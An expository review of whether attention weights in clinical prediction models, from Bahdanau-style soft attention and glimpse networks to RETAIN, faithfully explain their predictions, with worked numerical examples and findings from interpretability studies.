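# Attention Weights as Explanations in Clinical Prediction Models

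## What an attention weight is, and what it would have to show

A clinical prediction model takes what a hospital has recorded about a patient and returns the probability of some condition or event, such as heart failure within the year, an irregular heart rhythm, or damage to the retina from diabetes. Three kinds of record matter most here. A patient's history can be a sequence of visits, each a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. An electrocardiogram traces the heart's electrical activity and enters the model as a long row of voltages. A retinal photograph is a grid of pixels. Neural networks can predict from all three, but they use thousands or millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything to a doctor.

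Many of these networks contain an attention layer, which gives each part of the input (a visit, a stretch of the trace, a patch of the photograph) a number called an attention weight. The weights are never negative, and they sum to one for each patient. Developers can color the record by these weights and show the result, an attention map, next to the prediction. Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether the map shows why the model made its prediction, as it appears to.

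Clinicians have practical uses for such reasons. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency medicine doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care doctors were asked to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest when they had no such worry about the patient. The interviewees wanted to know which variables were behind a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgment and justify what they did next to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to recognize cases in which the model lacked part of the patient's history. A clinician in a study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, expected to open an explanation mainly when the prediction disagreed with their own impression. But most of the clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial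 intelligence applications*, an interview study on computer-read electrocardiograms, did not particularly want to know how an algorithm decided as long as its accuracy was high.

An explanation helps a doctor who disagrees with an alarm, though, only if it shows what the alarm was actually based on. To see whether an attention weight can show this, we need to look at what the layer computes.

### From the record to the prediction

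The usual attention layer comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) wanted to avoid compressing a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector, so they let their network use the representations of all the sentence's words each time it produced a word of the translation. Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the version for classification in *Attention is not Explanation*, and most clinical models use the same design.

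An encoder first turns the raw input into hidden states, one vector of numbers h₁, h₂, … for each position. A small scoring function then gives each hidden state a single number, its score s. One common choice is s = v · tanh(Wh), where the vector v and the matrix W hold learned values; if the task includes a separate question, the score depends on that as well. The softmax function converts the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

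αₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

Next the layer multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results to get one summary vector, α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … . An output layer turns that vector into a probability. Summing over every position in this way is called soft attention, whereas hard attention uses only selected positions.

Suppose a patient has three visits, in January, April and September, whose hidden states receive scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax exaggerates differences, because a visit that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. It also makes every weight relative, so if the January score fell, the weights for April and September would rise even though nothing about those visits had changed.

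Training adjusts the encoder, the scoring function and the output layer together to reduce prediction errors. Nobody labels the visits that ought to matter, and a standard training objective has no term for how closely a weight matches a visit's real influence, so any match would be a by-product of training.

### What the weight multiplies

An attention map shows a weight of 0.67 on the January visit, but the layer assigns that weight to the January hidden state, which can differ a good deal from the visit itself. Many models of patient records use a recurrent encoder, which reads the visits in order and carries information forward from each to the next; a bidirectional one also reads them backward. Bahdanau and colleagues designed theirs so that every hidden state would contain information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the nearby words. This helps with translation but makes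 the weights harder to use as explanations. If the January visit recorded a dangerous heart rhythm and the April visit was a routine blood test, the April hidden state may carry the January diagnosis, and a high weight on April would then look as if the model relied on the blood test. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the main cause of the problems they found with attention. Self-attention also mixes positions, because each position draws on the others.

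The other difficulty is that an attention weight doesn't show how the output layer uses a hidden state. In the simplest case, a linear output layer assigns each hidden state a value, multiplies that value by the attention weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the values for the January, April and September visits are 0, 2 and −1. January contributes nothing to the total, although it receives two thirds of the attention. April contributes about 0.5 and September about −0.1, which gives a total of 0.4 and a predicted probability of 0.60. The numbers in the January state might all be close to zero, or the output layer might multiply the nonzero ones by zero. The attention weight doesn't show either. It also doesn't show that September counted against the diagnosis, because attention weights are never negative. *Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and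 colleagues, 2023) raises this last point about models that analyse prostate tissue, where an attention map doesn't show whether a highlighted region is evidence for or against the label.

A large weight on an empty state still affects the total, because it takes weight away from the other states and so pulls the total toward zero. A doctor would be unlikely to infer that effect from a brightly colored visit.

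Trained networks do behave like this. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a widely used language model built on self-attention, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. It compared each attention weight with the length of the whole weighted vector, which measures how much goes into the sum. Punctuation marks and the separator tokens between passages received large weights but contributed little. For the separators, weight and vector length were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.69). This is plausibly because the weights have to sum to one, so when a unit has nothing useful to collect, its weight must still go somewhere, and weight on a near-empty vector adds little to the sum. The size of the effect may differ between ordinary English text and patient records, but the same arithmetic permits it in both.

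Low attention weights can be as misleading as high ones. In digital pathology, networks divide a tissue slide into many small patches and use attention to combine them. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction. According to *ReaMIL* (2026), the highly weighted patches alone are not guaranteed to be enough for the same prediction.

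How much of this applies depends on the model's design. *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a model so simple that most of it does not apply, because each weight multiplies an input variable directly and the sum goes straight to the output. In that model, a weight of zero removes the variable's value from the sum. Many networks have another layer of learned weights between the weighted values and the output, and that layer can shrink the largest weighted value to almost nothing or magnify the smallest.

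### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for judging explanations come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human. It can have either property without the other.

An example from dermatology shows how an explanation can seem plausible without being faithful to the model. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) discusses a public collection of skin photographs in which about half of the non-cancerous images contain colored patches and none of the cancerous ones do. A network trained on these photographs can learn to call a lesion harmless because there is a patch beside it. If the heat map for such a photograph highlighted the lesion's smooth, even border, a dermatologist would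 find it reasonable, but it would misrepresent why the network made its prediction. A map that highlighted the patch would be faithful, even though it would look absurd. It would also be more useful, because it would expose the fault before someone with a melanoma and a colored patch came to the clinic.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a decision has serious consequences, because the user mistakes it for the model's reasoning. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the same danger in medicine, where a persuasive explanation can lead clinicians to trust wrong advice. Asking doctors whether an attention map looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful, because they can judge only whether it matches what they would have looked for themselves.

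Attention weights can agree with human judgment about medical text without showing what the model relied on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven collections of documents in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. In one collection, reports of clinical trials, the attention weights matched the marked passages far better than chance (0.51, compared with 0.01 for random scores). Yet the model's confidence did not fall when the researchers deleted the most heavily weighted words or when they deleted words at random. The model was weak at its task, which limits what we can conclude from it, and on most of the other collections attention had little or no advantage in matching human choices. Still, the example shows that agreement with experts cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

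*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the main papers in the dispute share a narrow idea of explanation, in which explaining a prediction means identifying the inputs most responsible for it. Jain and Wallace derived two requirements from this idea. The first is that attention weights should agree with other measures of how important each input is. The second is that replacing the weights with very different ones should change the prediction, since otherwise the replacement would explain the output just as well. Both requirements are open to challenge, because the other measures are not ground truth either and a prediction may have more than one sufficient reason.

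Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Their question is more useful for a hospital, but it has no settled answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that can disagree.

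### The measures

Gradient importance measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one input. In its basic form, it is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to that input, so it does not show whether the effect is positive or negative. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed.

Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when the model runs again without one input. In the three-visit example, if the other hidden states stay the same, removing January shifts the weights to 0.73 for April and 0.27 for September, and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.77. January has an importance of 0.17, entirely because its weight is redistributed to the other two visits. With a recurrent encoder, removing January would also change the other hidden states.

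Two further measures, which DeYoung and colleagues adopted for their benchmark, apply to a group of inputs. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the inputs marked important, and a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other inputs, and a lower value is better. For example, if a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of heart failure, 0.30 without the five highlighted codes and 0.75 with only those five, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05.

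Both scores can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 on the clinical-trial reports without changing how well the model performed its task. A high score is therefore evidence about an explanation only if nobody has tuned the model to obtain it.

For the predictions themselves the common measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It carries almost no information about reasons. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, started from an attention network with over six million learned numbers that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital documents. They trained plain linear models, one per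 code, to imitate its outputs from word counts alone. Averaged over the codes, the network had an AUC of 0.906 and the imitation 0.901, although the two compute their answers in quite different ways. (The imitation was clearly worse at picking the best few codes: 48 percent of its top eight were right, against 70 percent for the network.)

### MIMIC

The documents in that study came from MIMIC-III, a database used often in research on attention in clinical models. Johnson and colleagues released it in 2016 in collaboration with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It holds de-identified records of intensive-care stays, including measurements, medications, treatments and staff notes. Hospital text is hard to share, and *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) attributes the popularity of MIMIC-III to the lack of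 any other public source of its type and scale. As a result, many findings about attention in medicine are based on one hospital's patients and the writing habits of its staff.

Much of the work uses the discharge summaries, which describe a patient's whole stay. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had 47,724 of them, labeled with 8,922 codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Staff assign these codes by hand, largely because most American health insurers require them. A model trained on the codes therefore learns to predict what the hospital coded, which does not always match the conditions the patient had.

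Jain and Wallace used the same summaries for two binary tasks, predicting whether a summary carries the code for diabetes and whether a patient's anemia is chronic or acute. The diabetes summaries average 1,858 words. At that length, the average attention weight is about 0.0005, so a word with a weight of only 0.05 has more than ninety times the average and stands out on an attention map.

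## From glimpses of an image to soft attention

Neural network researchers took the word "attention" from the study of vision. Human eyes see sharply only near the point of gaze, so people take in a scene by moving their eyes. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) describes attention as a bottleneck that lets only a small part of the incoming information reach short-term memory. Some early attention networks had a similar bottleneck because they received only small pieces of an image. The soft attention in most clinical models has no such bottleneck, since it processes the whole input and blends it, but researchers continued to describe it as a way of looking.

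### Saliency maps

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program meant to reproduce where a primate's attention goes when the animal has no particular task. The program takes a color photograph and makes increasingly blurry copies. Subtracting a blurry copy from a sharper one leaves the places that differ from their surroundings. The program does this for brightness, color and the orientation of edges, which gives 42 maps. It strengthens any map with one outstanding peak and weakens any map with many similar peaks, because a red dot stands out less when it is one of fifty. It then combines the maps into a saliency map, which gives each location one number for how much it stands out.

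Simulated neurons then compete until the most salient location wins, and a disk-shaped focus of attention moves there. The program suppresses that location for a simulated 500 to 900 milliseconds so that the focus moves to the next one. In one photograph, the focus went first to an orange telephone box. In other pictures, most of the locations it picked contained things like faces, flags and vehicles, though Itti and colleagues had no objective standard to check them against.

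The designers fixed all the program's parameters in advance. The program picks out locations for a slower recognition system to examine, but doesn't recognize anything itself. This kind of saliency map can't explain a prediction because there is no prediction yet.

### Foveal glimpses

A saliency map also saves less work than it seems to. Larochelle and Hinton remarked in *Learning to combine foveal glimpses with a third-order Boltzmann machine* (2010) that computing one amounts to fixating everywhere in the image. They instead treated each fixation as work to be limited, and trained a network to recognize images from a few glimpses and to choose where to look.

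Their artificial retina copies the pixels near a chosen point exactly and averages those farther away over hexagons that grow with distance. After each glimpse, a controller scores every possible next position. Training pushes each score toward the log-probability that the network assigns to the correct label after a glimpse there, so the controller learns to estimate how useful each glimpse would be.

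One of their tests used tiny images with a short white bar near the edge. The network had to report whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. A symbol in the center showed the bar's location but not its orientation, and the network used it only to place its one glimpse. The network classified all 48 possible images correctly when it was also trained to model the pixels, but did no better than chance when trained on the labels alone. The symbol is awkward to handle in an explanation because the network needed it to find the bar, yet it is not evidence for either answer.

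On photographs of faces showing seven expressions, a model that used six glimpses of each photograph was 62.7 percent accurate, compared with 58.2 percent for a standard classifier that used the whole photograph. The glimpses were large, though, with three covering about 60 percent of a photograph.

### Recurrent visual attention

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built the whole process into one recurrent network that repeats the same few steps for each glimpse. They trained it by reinforcement, which means rewarding good outcomes.

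A glimpse sensor cuts several square patches around the same point, each twice as wide as the one before, and shrinks the larger ones to the size of the smallest. Patches 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide all become 12-by-12 grids, so the middle of the glimpse is sharp and the outside is coarse. A small network combines the pixel values in these grids with the coordinates of the glimpse into a vector gₜ.

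The network then updates its hidden state, which is its only record of what it has read so far:

hₜ = max(0, Ahₜ₋₁ + Bgₜ + c)

The matrices A and B and the vector c are learned, and the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes a pair of coordinates from hₜ and draws the next location at random from a bell curve centered on them. After a set number of glimpses, an output layer turns the final state into a label.

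The random draw makes training harder. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each learned number would change the error. That works for the part of the network that produces the label, but it cannot pass through a location drawn at random. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the choice of location with a rule called REINFORCE. The network classifies an image and receives a reward R of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule then changes the learned numbers in the direction

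(R − b) ∇ log π(l)

added up over the glimpses and averaged over many runs. Here π(l) is the probability density of the location that the network drew, and b is a learned estimate of the reward at that stage. If b is 0.6 and the label turns out right, the factor is 0.4 and the locations in that run become more likely. If the label is wrong, the factor is −0.6 and they become less likely. A useless glimpse in a successful run gets credit along with the useful ones, and only over many runs do the differences show.

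The researchers tested the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With one random glimpse, 8 pixels wide, it got 42.85 percent of the digits wrong. With six glimpses the error fell to 1.29 percent, about the same as the 1.35 percent of an ordinary network given the whole digit. Glimpses helped more when the researchers hid a digit among fragments of others in a 100-by-100 image. Eight glimpses gave an error of 10.83 percent, against 16.51 percent for a small convolutional network, the standard design for images. In a simple game that rewarded only catching a falling ball, the best network caught it about 85 percent of the time. Its glimpses followed the ball near the bottom of the screen, although nobody had trained the network to do this.

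The path of the glimpses supports a firm conclusion about the pixels outside them. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and six 8-by-8 glimpses cover at most 384. The other 400 or more cannot have affected the label, because nothing computed from them ever entered the network. Anyone could paint over them and, with the same random draws, get exactly the same output. (The pixels inside the glimpses may or may not have mattered.)

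Coarse patches make this guarantee much less useful. For the 100-by-100 images, the sensor cut four patches, the largest 96 pixels wide, so a single glimpse at the center covered 92 percent of the image, most of it at low resolution.

Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, extended the method to house numbers photographed by Google Street View, and weakened in another way the guarantee that pixels outside the glimpses cannot affect the answer. Their network starts with a coarse view of the whole image to help it place the first glimpse. They worried that the network would simply classify the coarse view and ignore the glimpses, so they gave it two recurrent layers. The lower layer receives only the glimpses and produces the label. The upper layer receives the coarse view and sets the glimpse locations. A pixel outside every glimpse can therefore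 change the answer, but only by changing where the glimpses fall. On enlarged images, the best version misread 4.46 percent of the house numbers, compared with 5.60 percent for a convolutional network.

### Soft attention for translation

Bahdanau and colleagues worked on translation in the same year, and they dispensed with the random draw. Their layer computes a fresh set of weights for each word of the translation. The score for source word j depends on its hidden state hⱼ and on the state of the decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, just before it writes word i:

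eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

The function a is a small network, and a softmax turns its scores into weights. Each output word has its own set of weights, so a ten-word translation has ten sets, and every source word contributes to all ten weighted sums. Because the softmax and the weighted sum are both differentiable, backpropagation can train the whole system at once, without reinforcement learning.

Attention greatly improved translation quality. The network scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a similar network without attention scored 17.82. Longer training raised the new network's score to 28.45. An established system that translated phrase by phrase still scored higher, at 33.30, but the new network slightly outscored it on sentences without unknown words.

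Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights in a grid for each of four sentences, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay on the diagonal because English and French mostly share a word order. At "European Economic Area" the pattern correctly reversed, because the French is "zone économique européenne". These grids were among the first attention maps, and the researchers took them to show which English words counted as more important for each French word.

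The grids are convincing because a reader who knows both languages can see that the right words match, but these matches reveal little about the computation, as one of the researchers' examples shows. In French, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and the choice of "l'" over "le" or "la" depends on the next word. The network gave weight to both "the" and "man" when it produced "l'", which Bahdanau and colleagues count as an advantage of soft attention. But the hidden state for "the" already contains information about "man", so the network might have produced "l'" correctly with no weight on "man".

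### *Show, Attend and Tell*

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to a network that writes captions for photographs. An image network already trained to recognize objects turns each photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of vectors. Before writing each word, the captioning network scores all 196 vectors and converts the scores into weights.

Xu and colleagues offered two ways to use the weights. The soft version takes a weighted average of the vectors, as in translation. The hard version draws one location at random, with the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that location's vector. A vector with a weight of 0.3 makes up 30 percent of the average in the soft version and has a 30 percent chance of being the only vector used in the hard version.

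The hard version needed a training rule equivalent to REINFORCE and several measures to stabilize it, such as replacing the drawn vector with the soft average about half the time. The two versions performed about equally well. On COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, the hard version had a BLEU score of 25.0 and the soft version 24.3, while on METEOR, another measure of caption quality, the soft version led by 23.9 to 23.0. Soft attention was easier to train, which probably explains why later work mostly adopted it.

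People remember the paper for its pictures. Each shows a photograph with a white patch for one word of the caption. The patch for "frisbee", for example, lies on the frisbee. Xu and colleagues suggested that such pictures could also help explain mistakes. In the soft version's caption for one photograph, a woman was holding a clock, while the hard version's caption mentioned a donut. A patch for "clock" gives at least some idea of which object the network got wrong.

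To draw a patch for the soft version, the researchers enlarged the grid of weights by a factor of sixteen and blurred it. The result leaves out several details of the network, including a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the photograph contributes to each word. The soft version multiplies the whole average by this number before each word. If the number is 0.05, the word depends mostly on the words before it, but the weights still sum to one, so the patch looks just as bright.

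Training also pushes the weights in a direction that has nothing to do with any single word. Xu and colleagues added a penalty,

λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²

where αₜᵢ is the weight of location i at word t and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A ten-word caption has a total weight of ten to spread over 196 locations, so the penalty is lowest when every location gets the same total. It improved the captions. It also means that a location may receive weight at some word partly because it has had little so far.

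### Comparing the maps with people

Xu and colleagues reported that the patches matched human intuition very well, but showed only examples. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) measured the match in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*. They used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the things that a caption names, and calculated what share of the weight fell inside the right box. When they made the network produce the human caption, the share was 0.38, compared with 0.32 for equal weights everywhere. For phrases in the network's own captions that also occurred in a human one, it was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for equal weights. The maps were better than equal weights, but by less than the published pictures suggest. Training the weights directly on the boxes raised the share to 0.43 for the human captions and 0.58 for the network's own, and also improved the captions.

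Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied networks that answer questions about images. They showed people a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the regions someone would need to answer it. Then they ranked the locations in each human and network map by attention and compared the rankings. Two people's maps had an average correlation of 0.62. The most accurate network's maps had a correlation of 0.26 with the human ones, lower than the 0.46 for a map that favored the center of every image. When the researchers kept only the human maps that did not favor the center, the network's correlation dropped to 0.11.

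Both studies tested whether the maps are plausible, which leaves open whether they are faithful. Still, the results remove one reason for trusting the maps, which was that they seemed to agree well with common sense. Das and colleagues describe attention as an intermediate variable that a network produces to reduce its error. They call it "simply fortuitous" when the result happens to be interpretable.

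### What a dark area rules out

In the simplest glimpse model, a region that no glimpse touched had no effect on the output. The hard version of *Show, Attend and Tell* does not guarantee this, because "hard" means only that it passes on one of the 196 location vectors at each word. The captioning network computes its starting state from the average of all 196, so every part of the photograph has some influence before the first word. It also has to score every vector in order to draw one.

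Even the chosen vector can depend on more of the photograph than its white patch covers. Xu and colleagues note that the areas of the photograph behind neighboring vectors overlap heavily. The layer sizes of their image network imply that each vector can draw on a square 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel photograph. A vector near the middle can therefore depend on every pixel, although the nearest ones usually count most. On the attention map, each vector occupies a square 16 pixels wide before blurring.

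Soft attention adds a further difficulty, because small weights accumulate. Suppose six locations have weights of about 0.07 each and the other 190 have 0.003 each. The map would show six bright spots on a dark background, but the background would account for 57 percent of the weight in the average. Evidence spread thinly over the whole image, such as a change in overall color or texture, can therefore reach the output without any single location having a large weight.

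If a glimpse model had no coarse view, a doctor could use the dark part of its glimpse map to rule out an artifact at the edge of a photograph as the cause of a prediction. A dark area on a soft attention map doesn't justify that conclusion, so someone would have to remove the artifact and run the model again to find out whether it mattered.

### The language of looking

Mnih and colleagues could say almost literally that their network "looked" somewhere, because it received pixels only from where its sensor pointed. Researchers kept using the word for networks without such a sensor. Bahdanau and colleagues describe their translation network as looking back one word at a time. Xu and colleagues write that theirs learns to "fix its gaze" on objects, and that one benefit of attention is that people can visualize what the network "sees". Das and colleagues put "looking" in quotation marks in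 places, but in their title they ask whether humans and networks look at the same regions.

Medical researchers adopted both the method and the description. RETAIN, an early model of patient records, assigns soft weights to a patient's past visits. The review *Deep Learning in Cardiology* (2019) calls attention networks a popular method for interpretable models and explains them by analogy with the human ability to focus on one point at high resolution while perceiving the surroundings at low resolution. It distinguishes them from saliency maps, which in this review are maps of the output's gradient with respect to the input, not the maps of conspicuous places that Itti and colleagues computed. Its examples of attention come from medical histories, heartbeats in electrocardiograms and the retinal study by Poplin and colleagues.

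The comparison with human sight fits the glimpse networks well, but the review describes the retinal study as using soft attention. A cardiologist who took the comparison literally would think the network had processed the dark parts of a retinal photograph in less detail than the bright ones, when it had processed both at the same resolution.

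## Attention over patient records: RETAIN and its successors

The comparison with human attention also shaped RETAIN, which later papers on patient records still use as a baseline. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed it to process a record the way they thought doctors do, from the present back into the past, focusing on the key risk factors. To avoid the mixing of visits that occurs in a recurrent encoder, they had the attention layer weigh representations that each come from a single visit.

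### From codes to a prediction

RETAIN receives each visit as a list xⱼ of zeros and ones, with a one for every diagnosis, drug or procedure code that the visit contains. It multiplies the list by a learned matrix E to get the visit's embedding, a shorter vector of numbers:

vⱼ = E xⱼ

Each column of E corresponds to one code, so a visit's embedding is the sum of the columns for the codes in that visit and does not depend on any other visit.

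Two recurrent networks then read the embeddings from the latest visit to the earliest. One gives each visit a score, and a softmax converts the scores into visit weights α, which are ordinary attention weights and sum to one. The other produces a vector βⱼ for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1. Choi and colleagues call β "variable-level attention", but its entries can be negative and don't sum to one, so they are not attention weights in the strict sense.

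The name "variable-level attention" is also a little misleading because each entry of β belongs to a coordinate of the embedding, not to a particular code. The heart-failure model's embedding had 128 coordinates, and a single code usually has a value in every one. *RePrompT* (2026), which uses RETAIN to summarize patient records for a large language model, describes variable-level attention as highlighting the contribution of individual codes, but finding a code's contribution from β takes another calculation.

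The network combines everything into a context vector,

c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + α₂(β₂ ⊙ v₂) + …

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. For heart failure, a linear output layer computes the score w · c + b, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability.

Choi and colleagues say this inverts the standard design. Bahdanau and colleagues used a recurrent network to represent the words and a small ordinary network to weigh them, whereas RETAIN uses a simple embedding to represent the visits and recurrent networks to weigh them. Reading backward also lets the weights of an old visit change in light of later visits. If the network read forward and made a new prediction after every visit, the first visit would get the same score and β each time, because nothing comes before it. But this means that information from different visits still mixes in the weights.

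### The contribution of a code

Once the weights are known, the rest of the calculation consists of multiplying and adding. Choi and colleagues used this to split the score into one term for each code in each visit. They substituted the sum of the columns for vⱼ and rearranged:

score = b + the sum of all ωⱼₖ

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) xⱼₖ

Eₖ is the column of E for code k, and ωⱼₖ is the contribution of that code in visit j. If the visit doesn't contain the code, xⱼₖ is zero and so is the contribution. A positive contribution raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it. The contributions and b add up exactly to the score.

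Choi and colleagues explain predictions by the contribution ω, not by α alone. They write that the largest α identifies an influential visit but doesn't show why it was influential. The contribution also avoids two of the problems with plain attention weights, because it has a sign and includes what the output layer does with each embedding. Evidence that attention weights mislead people therefore doesn't necessarily count against RETAIN's contribution scores.

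The derivation requires a linear output layer directly after the context vector, which some recent systems no longer have. *RePrompT* passes RETAIN's summary of the record to a language model, so the contributions describe the summary and not the final prediction. *RASPER* (2026) also uses RETAIN as an encoder, to supply a patient representation to a larger system.

A small example shows why α can be a poor guide even to the visits. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate, the output weight w is 1 and b is 0. The earlier of two visits has α = 0.8, β = 0.1 and an embedding of 1. The later visit has α = 0.2, β = 0.9 and an embedding of 2. The contributions are

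0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36

so the earlier visit gets four times the attention but contributes less than a quarter as much.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *TRACER*, object that RETAIN multiplies its two levels of attention together, so the feature level already carries some of the information about visits. In the earlier example, if α were 0.2 and 0.8 and β were 0.4 and 0.225, the contributions would still be 0.08 and 0.36 and the prediction would be the same, but the later visit would now have the larger visit weight. Since the prediction error for this patient would also be the same, it would not favor either solution during training.

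### Removing a visit

Removing a visit can change the score by an amount that differs from the visit's contribution, because the contribution formula treats the weights as constants and removing a visit changes them. In the example, the score is 0.44 and the later visit contributes 0.36. Without the later visit, the earlier one is the only visit left, so its α rises from 0.8 to 1. If its β stays at 0.1, its contribution rises from 0.08 to 0.10, which is the new score. The score therefore falls by 0.34 rather than 0.36.

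That error is small, but removing the earlier visit gives a very different result. The later visit's α rises from 0.2 to 1, and its contribution rises from 0.36 to 1.80. The score increases by 1.36 and the predicted probability goes from 0.61 to 0.86, although the formula gave the removed visit a small positive contribution. This calculation doesn't have to assume that β stays fixed. The recurrent networks read the later visit first, so its β can't depend on the earlier one.

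If the other visits keep their scores and their β, removing a visit with weight α multiplies their contributions by 1/(1 − α). Removing a visit with a weight of 0.02 makes the other contributions about 2 percent larger, and removing one with a weight of 0.8 makes them five times as large. The contribution formula therefore predicts the effect of removing a visit much better when attention is spread over dozens of visits than when one visit has most of it.

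Removing a late visit can also change β for all the visits before it. If the earlier visit's β rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example, the score without the later visit would be 0.50, so removing a visit with a contribution of +0.36 would have raised the score. RETAIN's contributions add up to the score, but removing one visit can change the contributions of the others.

*Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), a study of blood-sugar forecasts for people with diabetes, points out that all of RETAIN's nonlinearity is in the calculation of the weights. It also illustrates what β adds. At some moments insulin or carbohydrates contributed strongly to the forecast while the glucose reading from the same moment contributed almost nothing, a contrast that a single α for the whole moment could not have produced.

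### Predicting heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. They selected 3,884 patients diagnosed with heart failure and 28,903 controls matched by age, sex and location. Each model used the codes recorded in the 18 months before a patient's diagnosis, or before the same date for the matched controls, to distinguish the two groups. The researchers grouped the codes into 615 categories and set aside 15 percent of the patients for testing.

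RETAIN had an AUC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. The standard deviations of the two networks were about 0.008, so the difference between them wasn't meaningful. Logistic regression received only the number of times each code occurred, not the order of the visits. An ordinary neural network with the same counts reached 0.8256, which suggests that order accounted for a good part of the gap. A variant of RETAIN with visit weights but no variable weights (β) reached 0.8717. The variable weights therefore didn't improve accuracy here, and the reason to include them was to explain the predictions.

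RETAIN did slightly worse than the recurrent network at predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. The recurrent network's top ten predictions included 69.1 percent of those diagnoses on average, compared with 67.7 percent for RETAIN's. In a later comparison on a different heart-failure dataset, *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare* found RETAIN the least accurate of all the models. The paper attributes this to RETAIN's direct use of visit embeddings in the final prediction, the same simplicity that makes it possible to calculate the contributions. Whether a hospital would lose accuracy by using RETAIN for its explanations seems to depend on the data.

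### One patient's record

Choi and colleagues showed a single patient from the test set as evidence that the contributions are a good explanation. The patient had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heart rhythm, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and later developed heart failure. RETAIN put the risk of heart failure at 0.2474. The codes for skin problems contributed little to this prediction, and the recent codes for heart problems contributed a lot.

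The researchers then reversed the order of the visits, and the predicted risk fell to 0.090. The embeddings were the same in both versions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the entire fall came from changes in α and β. This is good evidence that RETAIN uses the order of events. It also shows how much a prediction can depend on the weights, which the contribution formula holds fixed.

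In another version, Choi and colleagues added two kinds of drug to the record from day 219 onward, one to control the heart rhythm and one to prevent blood clots. The drug codes made negative contributions, especially toward the end, and the contributions of the rhythm disorder and the valve disease at the last visit shrank. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. They thought this suggested that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk.

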